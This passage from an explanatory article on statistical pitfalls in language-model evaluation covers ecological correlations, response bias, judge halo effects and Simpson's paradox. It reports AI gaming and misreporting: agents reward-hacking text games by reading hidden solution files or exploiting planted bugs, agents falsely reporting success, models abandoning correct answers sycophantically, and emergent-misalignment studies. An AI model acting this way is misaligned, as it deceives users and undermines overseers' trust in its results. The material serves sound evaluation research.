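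The opposite case rests on what the correlation is meant to estimate. If the question is how models differ, the right answer in the example is 0.70. The figure of 0.66 is slightly too low, and 0.035 is far too low. Bliese makes the same kind of adjustment to the data on working hours. The group averages have reliabilities of 0.92 for hours and 0.77 for well-being, and correcting for them moves the correlation from −0.71 to −0.83. As an estimate of how the groups differ, then, the supposedly inflated figure was too weak. (The correction can overshoot, because the reliabilities are themselves estimates.)

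Both sides are right, but about different quantities, and Klein and Kozlowski specify theirs in the quotation. A correlation between model averages is inflated as an estimate of the relation among responses, but not as a description of the models, unless something other than random error has raised it. An author who calls a correlation inflated should therefore say which quantity it overstates.

The correlation between model averages can also understate the correlation among single responses, so "inflated" is not always the right warning. Suppose that differences between models account for 10 percent of the variance in each trait, and that the traits correlate at 0.10 between models and 0.50 within them. The pooled correlation is then 0.46, much higher than the 0.10 between models. Robinson used the equation to show that a positive correlation between areas is at least as large as the pooled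 one whenever the correlation within areas is no larger than the pooled one. Robinson thought this condition always held for people in districts and states. Evaluators of language models can check whether it holds for the traits they measure.

The difference between the figures is easier to see as a bet. Someone picks two models, or two responses, from the evaluation with correlations of +0.80 between models and −0.10 within them, and bets that the bolder one is also the more deceptive one. If all scores follow a bell curve, the chance of winning is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians.

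| What the bettor compares | Correlation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| the long-run averages of two models | 0.80 | 80% |
| two responses from the whole pool | 0.03 | 51% |
| two responses from the same model | −0.10 | 47% |

The first row applies to a company choosing between two assistants. The company will receive thousands of responses from whichever one it picks, so that assistant's long-run average largely determines how much deception it gets overall. If the company had no deception scores, boldness would be a useful warning sign. The bottom row applies to a reviewer who can read only some of one model's responses. That reviewer would find slightly less deception by picking the boldest responses than by picking at random.

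The model-level correlation is of little help in predicting the deception score of a single response, even when the model is known. If single scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and 10 percent of their variance is between models, the models' averages have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while responses from the same model have one of about 1.9. A typical difference between two models is therefore small compared with the differences among one model's responses. Still, a model's average boldness predicts the deception of a pooled response far better than the response's own boldness does, with a correlation of 0.80 × √0.10, or 0.25, compared with 0.03.

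### More responses or more models

On a scatter plot of model averages, collecting more responses per model makes each point more accurate but doesn't add points. With only two models, the correlation between averages is always 1 or −1 (unless they tie on a trait), however many responses we collect, because a straight line passes through any two points.

Statistical tests reflect this limit. *Within- and Between-Group Correlation Methods*, the documentation for a software package, explains that a test of the correlation between groups has degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus two. Degrees of freedom are roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for the test. Five models leave three, whether each has 200 responses or 20,000. More responses do help when testing the correlation within groups, where the degrees of freedom equal the total number of responses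 minus the number of groups minus one. Five models with 200 responses each leave 994.

Suppose evaluators can collect at most 6,000 responses and want to detect the true model-level correlation of 0.70 from the earlier example, with between-model shares of 5 percent. They can spread the responses over few models or many. The last column shows the smallest correlation that is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

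| Design | Expected correlation | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 models, 1,200 responses each | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 20 models, 300 responses each | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 100 models, 60 responses each | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The five-model design has the most accurate averages but provides the weakest evidence that the correlation is real. The 100-model design gives a weaker correlation because its averages are noisier, but evaluators can estimate the noise and correct for it. Dividing the correlation of 0.53 by a reliability of 0.76 recovers 0.70. Evaluators can't make a similar correction if they happened to pick an unusual set of five models. Few evaluators have 100 different models to test, but after a few hundred responses per model, it is more useful to collect the next thousand from models that are not yet in the panel.

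Some published correlations use even fewer points. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (2025) compares benchmark scores with human ratings and computes a correlation for each of 8,800 pairs of a benchmark and a category of ratings. Each correlation uses only four average scores. If two traits are normally distributed and unrelated, a Pearson correlation from four points is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so one in five will be at least 0.8 or at most −0.8. Most of the paper's correlations are high and positive. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern if the 8,800 results were independent, but they all come from the same few averages, so a coincidence in how the models rank could affect thousands of correlations at once.

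Pooling responses does not make up for having few models. In the design with 20 models and 300 responses each, the pooled correlation is 0.035. It would be significant (p ≈ 0.007) in a test that treats the 6,000 responses as independent. But the within-model correlation in this example is zero, so the pooled correlation comes entirely from differences among models, for which the sample size is 20.

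Psychologists who study language models have warned about the same mistake. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that repeated answers to one prompt, each in a fresh conversation, may be independent draws from one model's possible outputs. Treating them like answers from different people still makes the sample look larger and the results more precise than they are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to plan their sample size around the number of independent units rather than the number of responses. The right unit depends on the claim. Different prompts can serve as the units for a claim about one model, but a claim that bolder models deceive more requires many models, preferably from different families.

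## Scores that correlate because of how they are measured

Averaging a model's scores removes most random error, but not error that shifts all of them in the same direction. For example, a judge might give extra points to a model that always writes long responses. If the judge does this when scoring two traits, the averages for those traits will correlate across models even if the traits are unrelated.

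In a hypothetical evaluation, boldness and deception are unrelated across models, and each trait has a true variance of 1 across models. The judge adds the same error to both of a model's scores, and this error also has a variance of 1 across models. Random error adds a variance of 20 to each score. The two scores of a single response then correlate at 1/22, or about 0.05, while averages over 300 responses correlate at 1/2.07, or 0.48. Averaging more responses strengthens this false correlation just as it would strengthen a true one. High reliability does not rule out the problem. Reliability rises from 0.09 to 0.97 here because its formula counts every lasting difference between the models' scores as real, including differences that the judge created.

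Errors of this kind can come from a model's habits in answering questions, from the judge, or from a scoring rule that mixes what a model can do with what it tends to do.

### Models that agree with everything

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, and others tend to disagree. Psychologists call such habits response biases and check for them by wording some items about a trait in the opposite direction from the others. In a test of neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset, "I worry about things" is a forward-worded item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-worded one. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, but someone who agrees with everything agrees with both.

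Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this check to 56 language models. Each model rated the 300 statements of a standard personality questionnaire from 1 to 5, with a new conversation for every statement. The paper describes the answer of respondent *i* to item *j* as

*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

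where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ*ᵢ the respondent's trait, *b*ᵢ the response bias and *ε*ᵢⱼ random error. The sign *k*ⱼ is +1 for a forward-worded item and −1 for a reverse-worded one. A respondent's average answer is therefore *θ* + *b* on forward items and 2*m* − *θ* + *b* on reverse items. The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance between the two averages across respondents is

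variance of the bias − variance of the trait

If two people have no response bias, and one has a neuroticism of 4 and the other 2, the first averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items, and the second averages 2 and 4. The correlation between forward and reverse averages is then negative. If both people instead have a neuroticism of 3, but one answers every item a point too high and the other a point too low, the first averages 4 on both kinds of item and the second averages 2 on both, so the correlation is positive. The sign of the correlation depends on whether respondents differ more in the trait or in the bias.

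Among 20,993 people who filled in the same questionnaire, the correlation *r* between forward and reverse averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits it measures. Among the 56 models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. The bias's share of the differences between respondents is (1 + *r*)/2, which is 9 to 16 percent for people and 81 to 90 percent for models. For neuroticism, the share is 9 percent for people and 84 percent for models.

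Leaving out the five models that gave the same number in reply to every statement only lowers the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. The result also barely changes without the reverse items that contain a negation, so trouble with negation doesn't explain it. The ten proprietary models, the most capable in the panel, had less response bias than the 46 open-weight ones, but their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively. Some models lean fairly consistently toward agreeing and others toward disagreeing, so the bias isn't simply a tendency to please.

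A small share for the trait doesn't by itself mean that language models have no traits, because models with the same strong trait would not differ in it. In this panel, however, most models came out near the midpoint on every trait. The bias is a lasting property of each model, but not the one the questionnaire is meant to measure.

Response bias can also create correlations between traits. Before averaging a scale, researchers flip the answers to reverse-worded items, so that a 5 becomes a 1. If a fraction *p* of the items are reverse-worded, the score equals *θ* + (1 − 2*p*)*b* plus random error, where *θ* is the trait and *b* is the bias. The bias cancels when half of the items are reverse-worded, but otherwise it affects every scale. Suppose two traits are unrelated, and the bias makes up 84 percent of the differences, as it did for neuroticism. If the bias is the same on both scales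 and random error is negligible, the wording of the items alone determines the correlation between the scores.

| Reverse-worded items in scale 1 | Reverse-worded items in scale 2 | Correlation between unrelated traits |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.84 |
| a quarter | a quarter | 0.57 |
| half | half | 0 |
| none | all | −0.84 |

With the human figure of 9 percent, the value in the first row would be only 0.09. A questionnaire that works reasonably well for people can therefore produce a nearly perfect false correlation between models. The table shows a worst case, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was less stable across different kinds of tests than within the same questionnaire.

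Researchers usually check a questionnaire by testing whether answers to its items correlate, but response bias makes this check unreliable too. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks with different proportions of reversed items. As that proportion rose, agreement among items fell sharply for models (*r* = −0.95) and much less consistently for people (*r* = −0.41). In models, items on scales with few or no reversed items correlated at 0.61 on average, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a solid trait. On balanced scales, the correlation was around zero.

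Some of the 29 were choices between gambles rather than questionnaires. If the risky gamble is always labeled B, a model that tends to pick the letter B appears risk-seeking. As with statements, the remedy is to label the risky gamble A half of the time.

Safety tests can have the same weakness. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measures hostility to human oversight by asking models to endorse or reject 402 statements that favor AI power or oppose human control. Endorsing a statement is always the bad answer, so a model that agrees with everything would score as hostile. The paper partly protects against this by comparing each model before and after additional training, because a tendency to agree that stays the same drops out of the difference. It would not drop out of a comparison between models.

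### Self-description and conduct

Personality questionnaires may work badly on language models because they ask about parties and moods. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. A statistical analysis of which answers went together yielded five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models described themselves consistently, with scores from the first 15 runs correlating with scores from the last 15 at 0.965 or higher on every scale.

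Contreras then compared these self-descriptions with the models' behavior. Each of the 25 models answered 20 everyday prompts five times, for a total of 2,500 responses. Three judge models rated every response on the five traits, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. Across models, self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.51, so they weren't just noise.

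Self-descriptions failed most clearly on guardedness. People rated this trait more reliably than any other, yet their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-descriptions. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with 25 models the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and models that called themselves wordy hardly wrote more words (0.12). Some items asked for agreement with a statement, and others asked the model to choose what it would do in a described situation. The two kinds of items ranked the models in unrelated orders on the same traits.

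A model's questionnaire score is therefore poor evidence of how it behaves, however stable the score is. If two self-reported traits correlate across models, the correlation is evidence of how the models describe themselves, but very weak evidence of whether the behaviors go together.

In the same study, averaging also raised the agreement between people and judges. On the 300 responses that both rated, their scores for single responses correlated at 0.60 for guardedness and 0.14 for deference. When Contreras averaged the same ratings by model, the correlations rose to 0.78 and 0.38. All four may be somewhat high because the 300 responses were chosen to cover the full range of the judges' scores. Self-described verbosity shows a similar gap, correlating with human ratings at 0.40 across model averages. In an analysis of the 906 individual ratings, however, a difference of one standard deviation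 in self-description predicted a difference of only 0.08 standard deviations in the human rating.

Less noise is the obvious reason that averages agree more strongly, but people and judges could also both like some models' style, and averaging would preserve that shared preference too.

Reverse-worded items can also create misleading correlations if their answers are not reversed before averaging. An earlier version of the analysis omitted this step for some answers. The resulting guardedness scores correlated at −0.42 with the correct ones and produced a positive link between self-described and rated guardedness that disappeared after the correction.

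### One judge, several traits

Most behavioral evaluations use a judge model rather than self-description, which avoids the tested model's response bias but introduces the judge's own biases. The best-known of these involves length. In Contreras's data, the models' average word counts correlated at 0.87 with the judges' ratings of verbosity and at 0.44 with human ratings. The judges apparently treated verbosity as little more than length, while people also considered other things.

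Evaluators often control for length by removing the part of each score that length predicts and correlating what is left. This doesn't always solve the problem. Self-described responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. After Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlations rose to 0.67 and 0.30. Something other than these features seems to connect the judges' ratings to the models' self-descriptions, and Contreras suggests it is a shared idea, learned in training, of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The evidence for this is thin, because the gap between 0.53 and 0.18 is barely significant (*p* = 0.04) and would not be significant after correcting for testing five traits.

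Scores can also correlate because one judge rates several traits of the same response. People tend to let a general impression color their judgments of separate qualities, which is called the halo effect. Thorndike named it in 1920 after finding that army officers' ratings of their subordinates' separate qualities were too closely related to be believable. A judge model might likewise give a confident, vivid answer higher scores for boldness, depth and aggression, although the rubric defines these separately.

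A halo effect can produce a weak correlation across single responses and a much stronger one across model averages. Suppose two traits are unrelated, and the judge's general impression accounts for 15 percent of the variance in each score. Of those 15 percentage points, 5 come from lasting differences between models and 10 from differences among one model's responses. Real differences between models account for another 5 percent of the variance, and the remaining 80 percent is unrelated variation within models. The within-model correlation is then 0.10/0.90, or 0.11, while the correlation between averages of 300 responses per model is 0.49.

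The example also shows a limit of response-level analysis. The within-model correlation of 0.11 is as spurious as the 0.49, because the halo affects individual responses too. Analyzing responses within each model removes errors that are constant for that model, but not errors that vary from response to response.

A self-published post by Osterbur from January 2026 illustrates the problem, though its numbers shouldn't count as evidence about language models in general. Three judge models scored the responses of 45 models on nine traits, giving all nine scores at once. Osterbur averaged depth and authenticity into "sophistication", and transgression, aggression, tribalism and grandiosity into "disinhibition". Across the models' averages, the two correlated at between 0.46 and 0.72, depending on what Osterbur added to the prompts. Osterbur concludes that more sophisticated models are less inhibited.

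A halo effect could easily produce such a figure. With the plain prompts, the models averaged 1.54 for disinhibition on a scale from 1 to 10, with a standard deviation across models of only 0.19. If the judges gave vivid writing an extra 0.1 or 0.2 points for aggression or grandiosity, the increase would be as large as the typical difference between models.

Osterbur defends the scores on the grounds that the three judges agreed well with one another and that sophistication correlated at 0.88 with results on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. But the judges would agree just as well if they were all subject to the same halo effect. The GPQA result suggests that their idea of depth tracks ability, but it doesn't show that they kept depth out of their disinhibition scores. The post also reports that disinhibition correlates with the benchmarks at 0.60 to 0.71, but that correlation would also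 appear if the judges' impressions of sophistication had influenced their disinhibition scores.

The halo explanation also has a weakness, because an ordinary halo effect reflects approval. A judge who likes a response should rate it deeper and *less* aggressive, which would make the correlation negative. The explanation fits a positive correlation only if the judges' general impression was of forcefulness rather than quality. That is plausible for vivid, unhedged writing, but the post doesn't test it.

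The post gives no correlation between the two traits across individual responses, either pooled or within models. It uses the individual scores only to measure agreement between judges. It is therefore unknown, even for these data, whether a model's more sophisticated responses are also its less inhibited ones. Osterbur acknowledges that scoring all traits at once may have skewed the results and proposes scoring one at a time. Correlating one judge's sophistication scores with another judge's disinhibition scores would be less work, because it needs no new scores. This would remove the effect of impressions peculiar to one judge, but not of impressions that all the judges share.

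### Ability mixed with conduct

Some scores for conduct depend on ability by design. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, made this concern prominent. It correlated safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the benchmarks rose with capability. A developer could therefore present a gain in capability as progress on safety. The dependence on ability makes capable models look better on these benchmarks, but under other scoring rules it makes them look worse.

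AgentHarm, another benchmark from 2024, gives AI agents harmful tasks that take several steps, such as committing fraud. Its harm score gives credit for the parts of the task that the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can score about as low as one that refuses. This makes sense for measuring how much damage an agent could do, because an unfinished fraud hurts few people, but it is a poor measure of willingness.

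Suppose a weak model attempts 80 of 100 harmful tasks and completes 25 percent of those, while a strong model attempts 40 and completes 90 percent of those. Suppose also that only completed tasks count toward the score.

| Model | Attempted | Completed | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Strong | 40 | 36 | 36% |

The strong model looks nearly twice as harmful, although it agrees to harmful requests half as often. If every model attempted the same number of tasks, harm scores would have a correlation of 1 with capability, even though the models were equally willing to do harm. AgentHarm also reports how often models refuse, which helps to separate willingness from ability.

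Lack of ability can also make a model look worse. Domingues and colleagues study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. For some of the behaviors they measure, the judge compares each response with a correct answer. In one test of sycophancy, the user asserts a wrong answer, and a model that agrees counts as sycophantic. But a model may agree because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Similarly, a false statement may count as deception when the model has only made a factual mistake. Across a panel of models, these errors would make the weaker ones look more deceptive and sycophantic, which would lower the correlation between capability and misbehavior, whereas AgentHarm's rule raises it.

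Domingues and colleagues built several checks against this into their benchmark. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight behaviors before and after. They score the change in a behavior's rate, *r*, as a fraction of the room it had to grow:

change = (*r* after − *r* before) / (1 − *r* before)

The judges rate coherence separately, and responses that score 50 or less out of 100 don't count toward the misbehavior rate. Refusals count as good behavior on requests for dangerous content, but are left out of the calculation for deception and sycophancy because a refusal contains no answer to compare with the correct one. For example, if a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts and misbehaves on 20, its misbehavior rate is 20 percent with refusals included and 40 percent without them.

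For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers trained a control version of each model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehavior, so neither the test prompts nor the training procedure can be the main cause. The controls are less informative about lost knowledge, because training on wrong answers may replace some of what a model had learned correctly, and the controls were trained on right answers.

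Ability therefore also has to be tested directly. Domingues and colleagues tested each model on science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions before and after training, and they treat a result as doubtful if misbehavior rose while the average score fell by more than five percentage points. Ministral-3-14B had by far the largest rise in misbehavior, 0.565 on the scale above, but it also lost 6.7 points of ability, so part of the rise may be due to lost ability. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability, 5.9 points, but its misbehavior rose by only 0.217. Llama-3.3-70B lost just 1.7 points, and its misbehavior rose by 0.306. Lost ability can't account for the whole effect, but three general tests could miss the loss of the particular facts that a deception prompt covers, and Domingues and colleagues accept that they cannot fully exclude this.

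To separate lying from ignorance, an evaluator can ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with an incentive to lie. A model that answers correctly the first time and incorrectly the second knew the right answer. The evaluator can remove most of the ambiguity by leaving out questions that a model gets wrong when asked neutrally, but each model is then scored on a somewhat different set of questions.

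### When errors become rare

Ability can also affect a score through its denominator. Suppose an evaluation gives two agents 100 tasks each and counts how often each agent reports success on a task it failed.

| Agent | Failed tasks | False reports of success | Share of failures | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50 | 10 | 20% | 10% |
| Stronger | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5% |

The stronger agent is more than twice as likely to lie about a failure, but a user who gives it 100 tasks receives half as many lies. Both figures are correct, and either could be charted as the "deception rate". The share of failures that an agent lies about can also rise without any change in honesty. If the stronger agent mostly stopped making the obvious mistakes that agents tend to admit, its remaining failures would be the ones they tend to hide.

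*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* reports a share of this kind, the proportion of a model's wrong answers that match a predicted fallacy. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave 38 language models 383 logic problems that a psychological theory predicts people will get wrong in a specific way. In a simple case, the premises are "She is quiet and clever, or tall and athletic" and "She is quiet". Many people conclude that she is clever, but this doesn't follow, because she could be quiet, tall and athletic. The share was higher for models with higher scores on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences (*ρ* = 0.36, *p* = 0.03).

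The models' overall accuracy had no correlation with their Arena scores (*r* = 0.004), so a drop in total errors doesn't explain why human-like errors were a larger share of stronger models' mistakes. The mix of errors seems to have changed. This doesn't establish that stronger models commit more fallacies. Richardson and colleagues found no significant relation between capability and fallacies as a share of all answers, but accuracy ranged from 19 to 92 percent, which makes that share noisy and a modest trend hard to see.

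The evidence for the trend itself is also modest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral supplied 22 of the 38 models, so the panel contains fewer than 38 independent cases. The share of errors that are fallacies is much less certain for models that make few errors, but an ordinary correlation gives every model the same weight. The most accurate model got only about 32 problems wrong. If 30 percent of its errors were fallacies, the standard error of that share would be about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 points for a model of average accuracy, which made about 227 errors.

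## Correlations that change direction between levels

Even when scores contain none of these errors, success and misbehavior can be positively correlated across models and negatively correlated within each model. Suppose evaluators give a weak and a strong model the same 100 easy and 100 hard programming tasks, each in two versions. One version has a shortcut, such as a file with the expected answers, and the evaluators count how often the model uses it. The other has no shortcut, so the evaluators can measure how often the model solves the task without counting copied answers as successes.

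| Model | Tasks | Solved without a shortcut | Cheated when there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | easy | 50% | 2% |
| Weak | hard | 10% | 10% |
| Weak | all | 30% | 6% |
| Strong | easy | 90% | 10% |
| Strong | hard | 50% | 40% |
| Strong | all | 70% | 25% |

The strong model solves more tasks than the weak one and also cheats more. Yet each model cheats more on the hard tasks, where it succeeds less. Both patterns could easily occur together, because a strong model may be better at finding shortcuts, and any model has more use for a shortcut when it can't solve the task.

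Across the four combinations of model and difficulty, the correlation between success and cheating is exactly 0, because the positive covariance between models cancels the negative covariance within them.

As with speed and typos, each pattern misleads anyone who applies it to the wrong comparison. A user who knows only that cheating is correlated with failure might switch to the strong model to reduce cheating, and would see it rise from 6 to 25 percent.

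Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, work out when pooling can hide or reverse a trend. The average outcome *Y* at a given value *x* is a weighted average over the groups *g*:

E[*Y* | *x*] = Σ P(*g* | *x*) · E[*Y* | *x*, *g*]

As *x* increases, this average can change because the outcome changes inside the groups or because the mix of groups changes. If the outcome falls or stays flat inside every group, the overall average can rise only if the mix shifts toward groups that have higher outcomes at the same *x*. A changing mix of users made the average Reddit comment shorter over time, although users who had joined in the same year wrote longer comments as time passed. Early joiners wrote the longest comments, and they made up a shrinking share of users.

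The invented models meet both conditions. Their success rates differ, and where both have a 50 percent success rate, one cheats on 2 percent of tasks and the other on 40 percent.

### Choosing a language to learn from

In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) found a reversal of this kind in real models. They trained three multilingual models to pick out names, places, organizations and dates in one African language, then tested them in another. The twelve languages gave 132 ordered pairs of training and test languages. They wanted to predict which pairs would work well without training on all of them.

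A model represents a sentence as a list of numbers. The predictor, called the "cosine gap", measures how much more similar these lists are for translations of the same sentence than for arbitrary pairs of sentences. A large gap suggests that the model represents the two languages compatibly. The score in the table, F1, combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

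| Model | Average gap | Average F1 | Correlation across language pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | 0.035 | 0.35 | +0.60 |
| AfroXLM-R | 0.010 | 0.55 | +0.37 |
| Serengeti | 0.004 | 0.52 | +0.51 |
| All three pooled | | | −0.18 |

Within every model, a larger gap goes with better transfer. The pooled correlation is negative because AfriBERTa has by far the largest gaps and the lowest scores. Its large gaps may be a poor measure of how well it aligns languages. Some models place all their sentences close together, which shrinks every gap, so a gap of 0.035 in one model and 0.004 in another may not be on the same scale. AfriBERTa is also the smallest of the three models, and its original training covered only six of the twelve languages. Either could lower its scores.

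For AfriBERTa, the training language with the largest gap was the best option for half of the test languages, compared with 9 percent for a random choice. A user who trusted the pooled correlation would instead choose the language with the smallest gap.

The 132 pairs reuse the same twelve languages, so they provide less evidence than 132 independent cases. Still, the correlation is positive in all three models, and it is also positive in all three for part-of-speech labeling (0.47 to 0.56). The negative trend between models is based on only three points.

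### Probable texts and good texts

A reversal can also occur inside a single model, between its individual responses and the averages of large batches of them. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, studied models that developers had trained further to produce text people prefer. In such training, a reward model gives each text *y* a score *r*(*y*) for quality. If *p*(*y*) is the text's probability under the original model, its probability under the ideal trained model is

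*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *β* sets how closely the trained model must stay to the original, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log *q*(*y*) = log *p*(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/*β* − log *Z*

For a single text, log *q* can be high or low, so probability and reward can both be high at once. In a large batch of texts drawn from *q*, however, the average of log *q* settles near a fixed value. Since *Z* is also fixed,

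average log *p* + average *r*/*β* ≈ constant

A batch with a higher average log-probability must therefore have a lower average reward, even if more probable texts tend to be better. The paper also shows that the probability of the average differing from its fixed value by more than *ε* is at most *V*/(*Nε*²), where *N* is the number of texts and *V* is the variance of log *q* across texts.

To test this, Tan and colleagues used a preference-trained version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They generated 2,000 texts with each of 25 sampling settings, which control how often the model picks less likely words. Probability and reward had a rank correlation of +0.38 across individual texts but a Pearson correlation of −0.93 across batch averages.

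The second figure, −0.93, comes from 50,000 batches but effectively compares only 25 settings of one model. The researchers made the batches by drawing repeatedly from the same 25 sets of texts, and each batch contained 200,000 draws, so batches from one setting hardly differ. The constant in the equation can change with the setting, so the derivation alone doesn't guarantee that all 25 settings will fall along one line, though the experiment suggests that they nearly do.

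The argument builds on a translation study from earlier that year, *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024), which asked whether accurate translations are also fluent. One of its examples is "I issued you a refund of the book", which has several acceptable German translations. The one with the most natural wording scored 25.0 out of 25 for fluency and 23.0 for accuracy. Another, which used a more exact verb in a formal tense, scored 23.0 for fluency and 25.0 for accuracy.

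Most source sentences showed this trade-off among their translations. When the researchers pooled the translations of all sentences, the correlation between human ratings of accuracy and fluency was +0.39 for machine translations. This is likely because some sentences are easier to translate than others, so their translations get high ratings for both. For translations by learners, the pooled correlation was −0.09, which the researchers treat as no correlation. More than 60 percent of the learners' translations had the maximum rating for each quality, which leaves little variation to correlate.

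Lim and colleagues also estimated accuracy and fluency from the probabilities of a translation model. The pooled correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.63 to 0.69 across three data sets, but most individual sentences again showed a trade-off. The pooled figures may partly reflect length, because a longer text has a lower probability even if it is idiomatic. The human ratings and the model-based estimates also differed on which sentences had the strongest trade-offs, so they do not measure quite the same thing.

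Lim and colleagues use "corpus level" to mean individual translations pooled across sentences, whereas Tan and colleagues use it to mean averages of whole batches. Both found mostly positive correlations in pooled texts, but Lim and colleagues found a negative correlation among translations of the same sentence, and Tan and colleagues found one among batch averages.

### Cheating at hard games, abandoning correct answers

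Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested whether making a task harder increases reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw to score well without doing the task as intended. Their agents played text games and could browse a simulated file system. The file system contained a hidden file with the solution and the game's source code, which had a planted bug. Software recorded when an agent read the solution or exploited the bug, so the experiment needed no judge model.

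Five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, the number of allowed guesses fell from six to two. Hacking increased with difficulty for most models and games. Because the researchers set the difficulty, this is better evidence that difficulty increases hacking than a correlation across tasks that happen to differ in difficulty.

The individual rates are rough, however, because each model played each game only ten times per level, so a rate of 50 percent has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Some of the additional hacks could also be accidental. The bug in Tower of Hanoi lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which a struggling player might do by mistake. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they also quote reasoning in which models notice a bug and decide to exploit it.

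Hacking decreased when the researchers made the shortcut, rather than the game, harder. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the Wordle solution in every run when the prompt gave its location, and in none when they had to look for it. It is unclear whether they couldn't find it or didn't try. But if stronger models are better at searching, they could hack more on average even though each model hacks most when it is struggling, as in the invented example.

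The paper's leaderboard provides only weak evidence of such a pattern across models. For 12 models, the average hack rate correlates at 0.33 with the win rate in games without a hack. Without Gemma 4 31B, which wins least and rarely hacks, the correlation falls to 0.08. The win rate is also a somewhat misleading measure of skill, because if a model hacks mostly in hard games, the remaining games are easier than average. In the invented example, excluding games with a hack would raise the strong model's success rate from 70 to 74 percent.

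A test of sycophancy gives the opposite pattern within models. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, asked three models the same multiple-choice questions in six languages, with 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 100 from a multilingual version of MMLU. They then challenged each answer, for example by claiming that most people disagree. They measured "true sycophancy" as how often a model abandons a correct answer.

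The table gives each model's averages and the correlation between accuracy and switching across the six languages. The last column shows that correlation recalculated from the rates the paper reports for each language.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Switched from correct answers | Reported correlation | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 48% | 49% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 50% | 64% | 0.83 | 0.43 |
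| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 64% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 65% | 42% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| GPT 5.4 mini, TruthfulQA | 77% | 21% | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| GPT 5.4 mini, MMLU | 80% | 23% | 0.83 | −0.15 |

Of the three models, the more accurate ones switched answers less often. But within a model, switching was usually more common in the languages where the model was more accurate. Qwen, for example, was most accurate in English, where it abandoned over 60 percent of its correct answers. In Japanese, its weakest language, it abandoned 10 percent of its correct answers on one test and 25 percent on the other.

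The recalculated figures make the positive trend within models look less certain, and for GPT 5.4 mini on MMLU they change its sign. A second analysis in the paper also supports the trend only weakly. It estimates an odds ratio for each row, where a value above 1 means higher accuracy goes with more switching. Five of the six ratios are above 1, but only one has a 95 percent interval that excludes 1. The ratio below 1 is again for GPT 5.4 mini on MMLU, at 0.74.

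With only six languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Each accuracy also has a margin of error of 7 to 10 percentage points, while GPT 5.4 mini's accuracy varies by only 7 or 8 points between languages. Much of the order of the languages by its accuracy may therefore be due to chance.

The correlations in the games and the sycophancy test probably differ in direction because success plays a different role in each. In the games, cheating can replace success, so it is most useful when honest play fails. In the sycophancy test, a model must answer correctly before it can count as sycophantic, and giving in doesn't help it answer. Higher accuracy may also add correct answers that the model abandons more easily.

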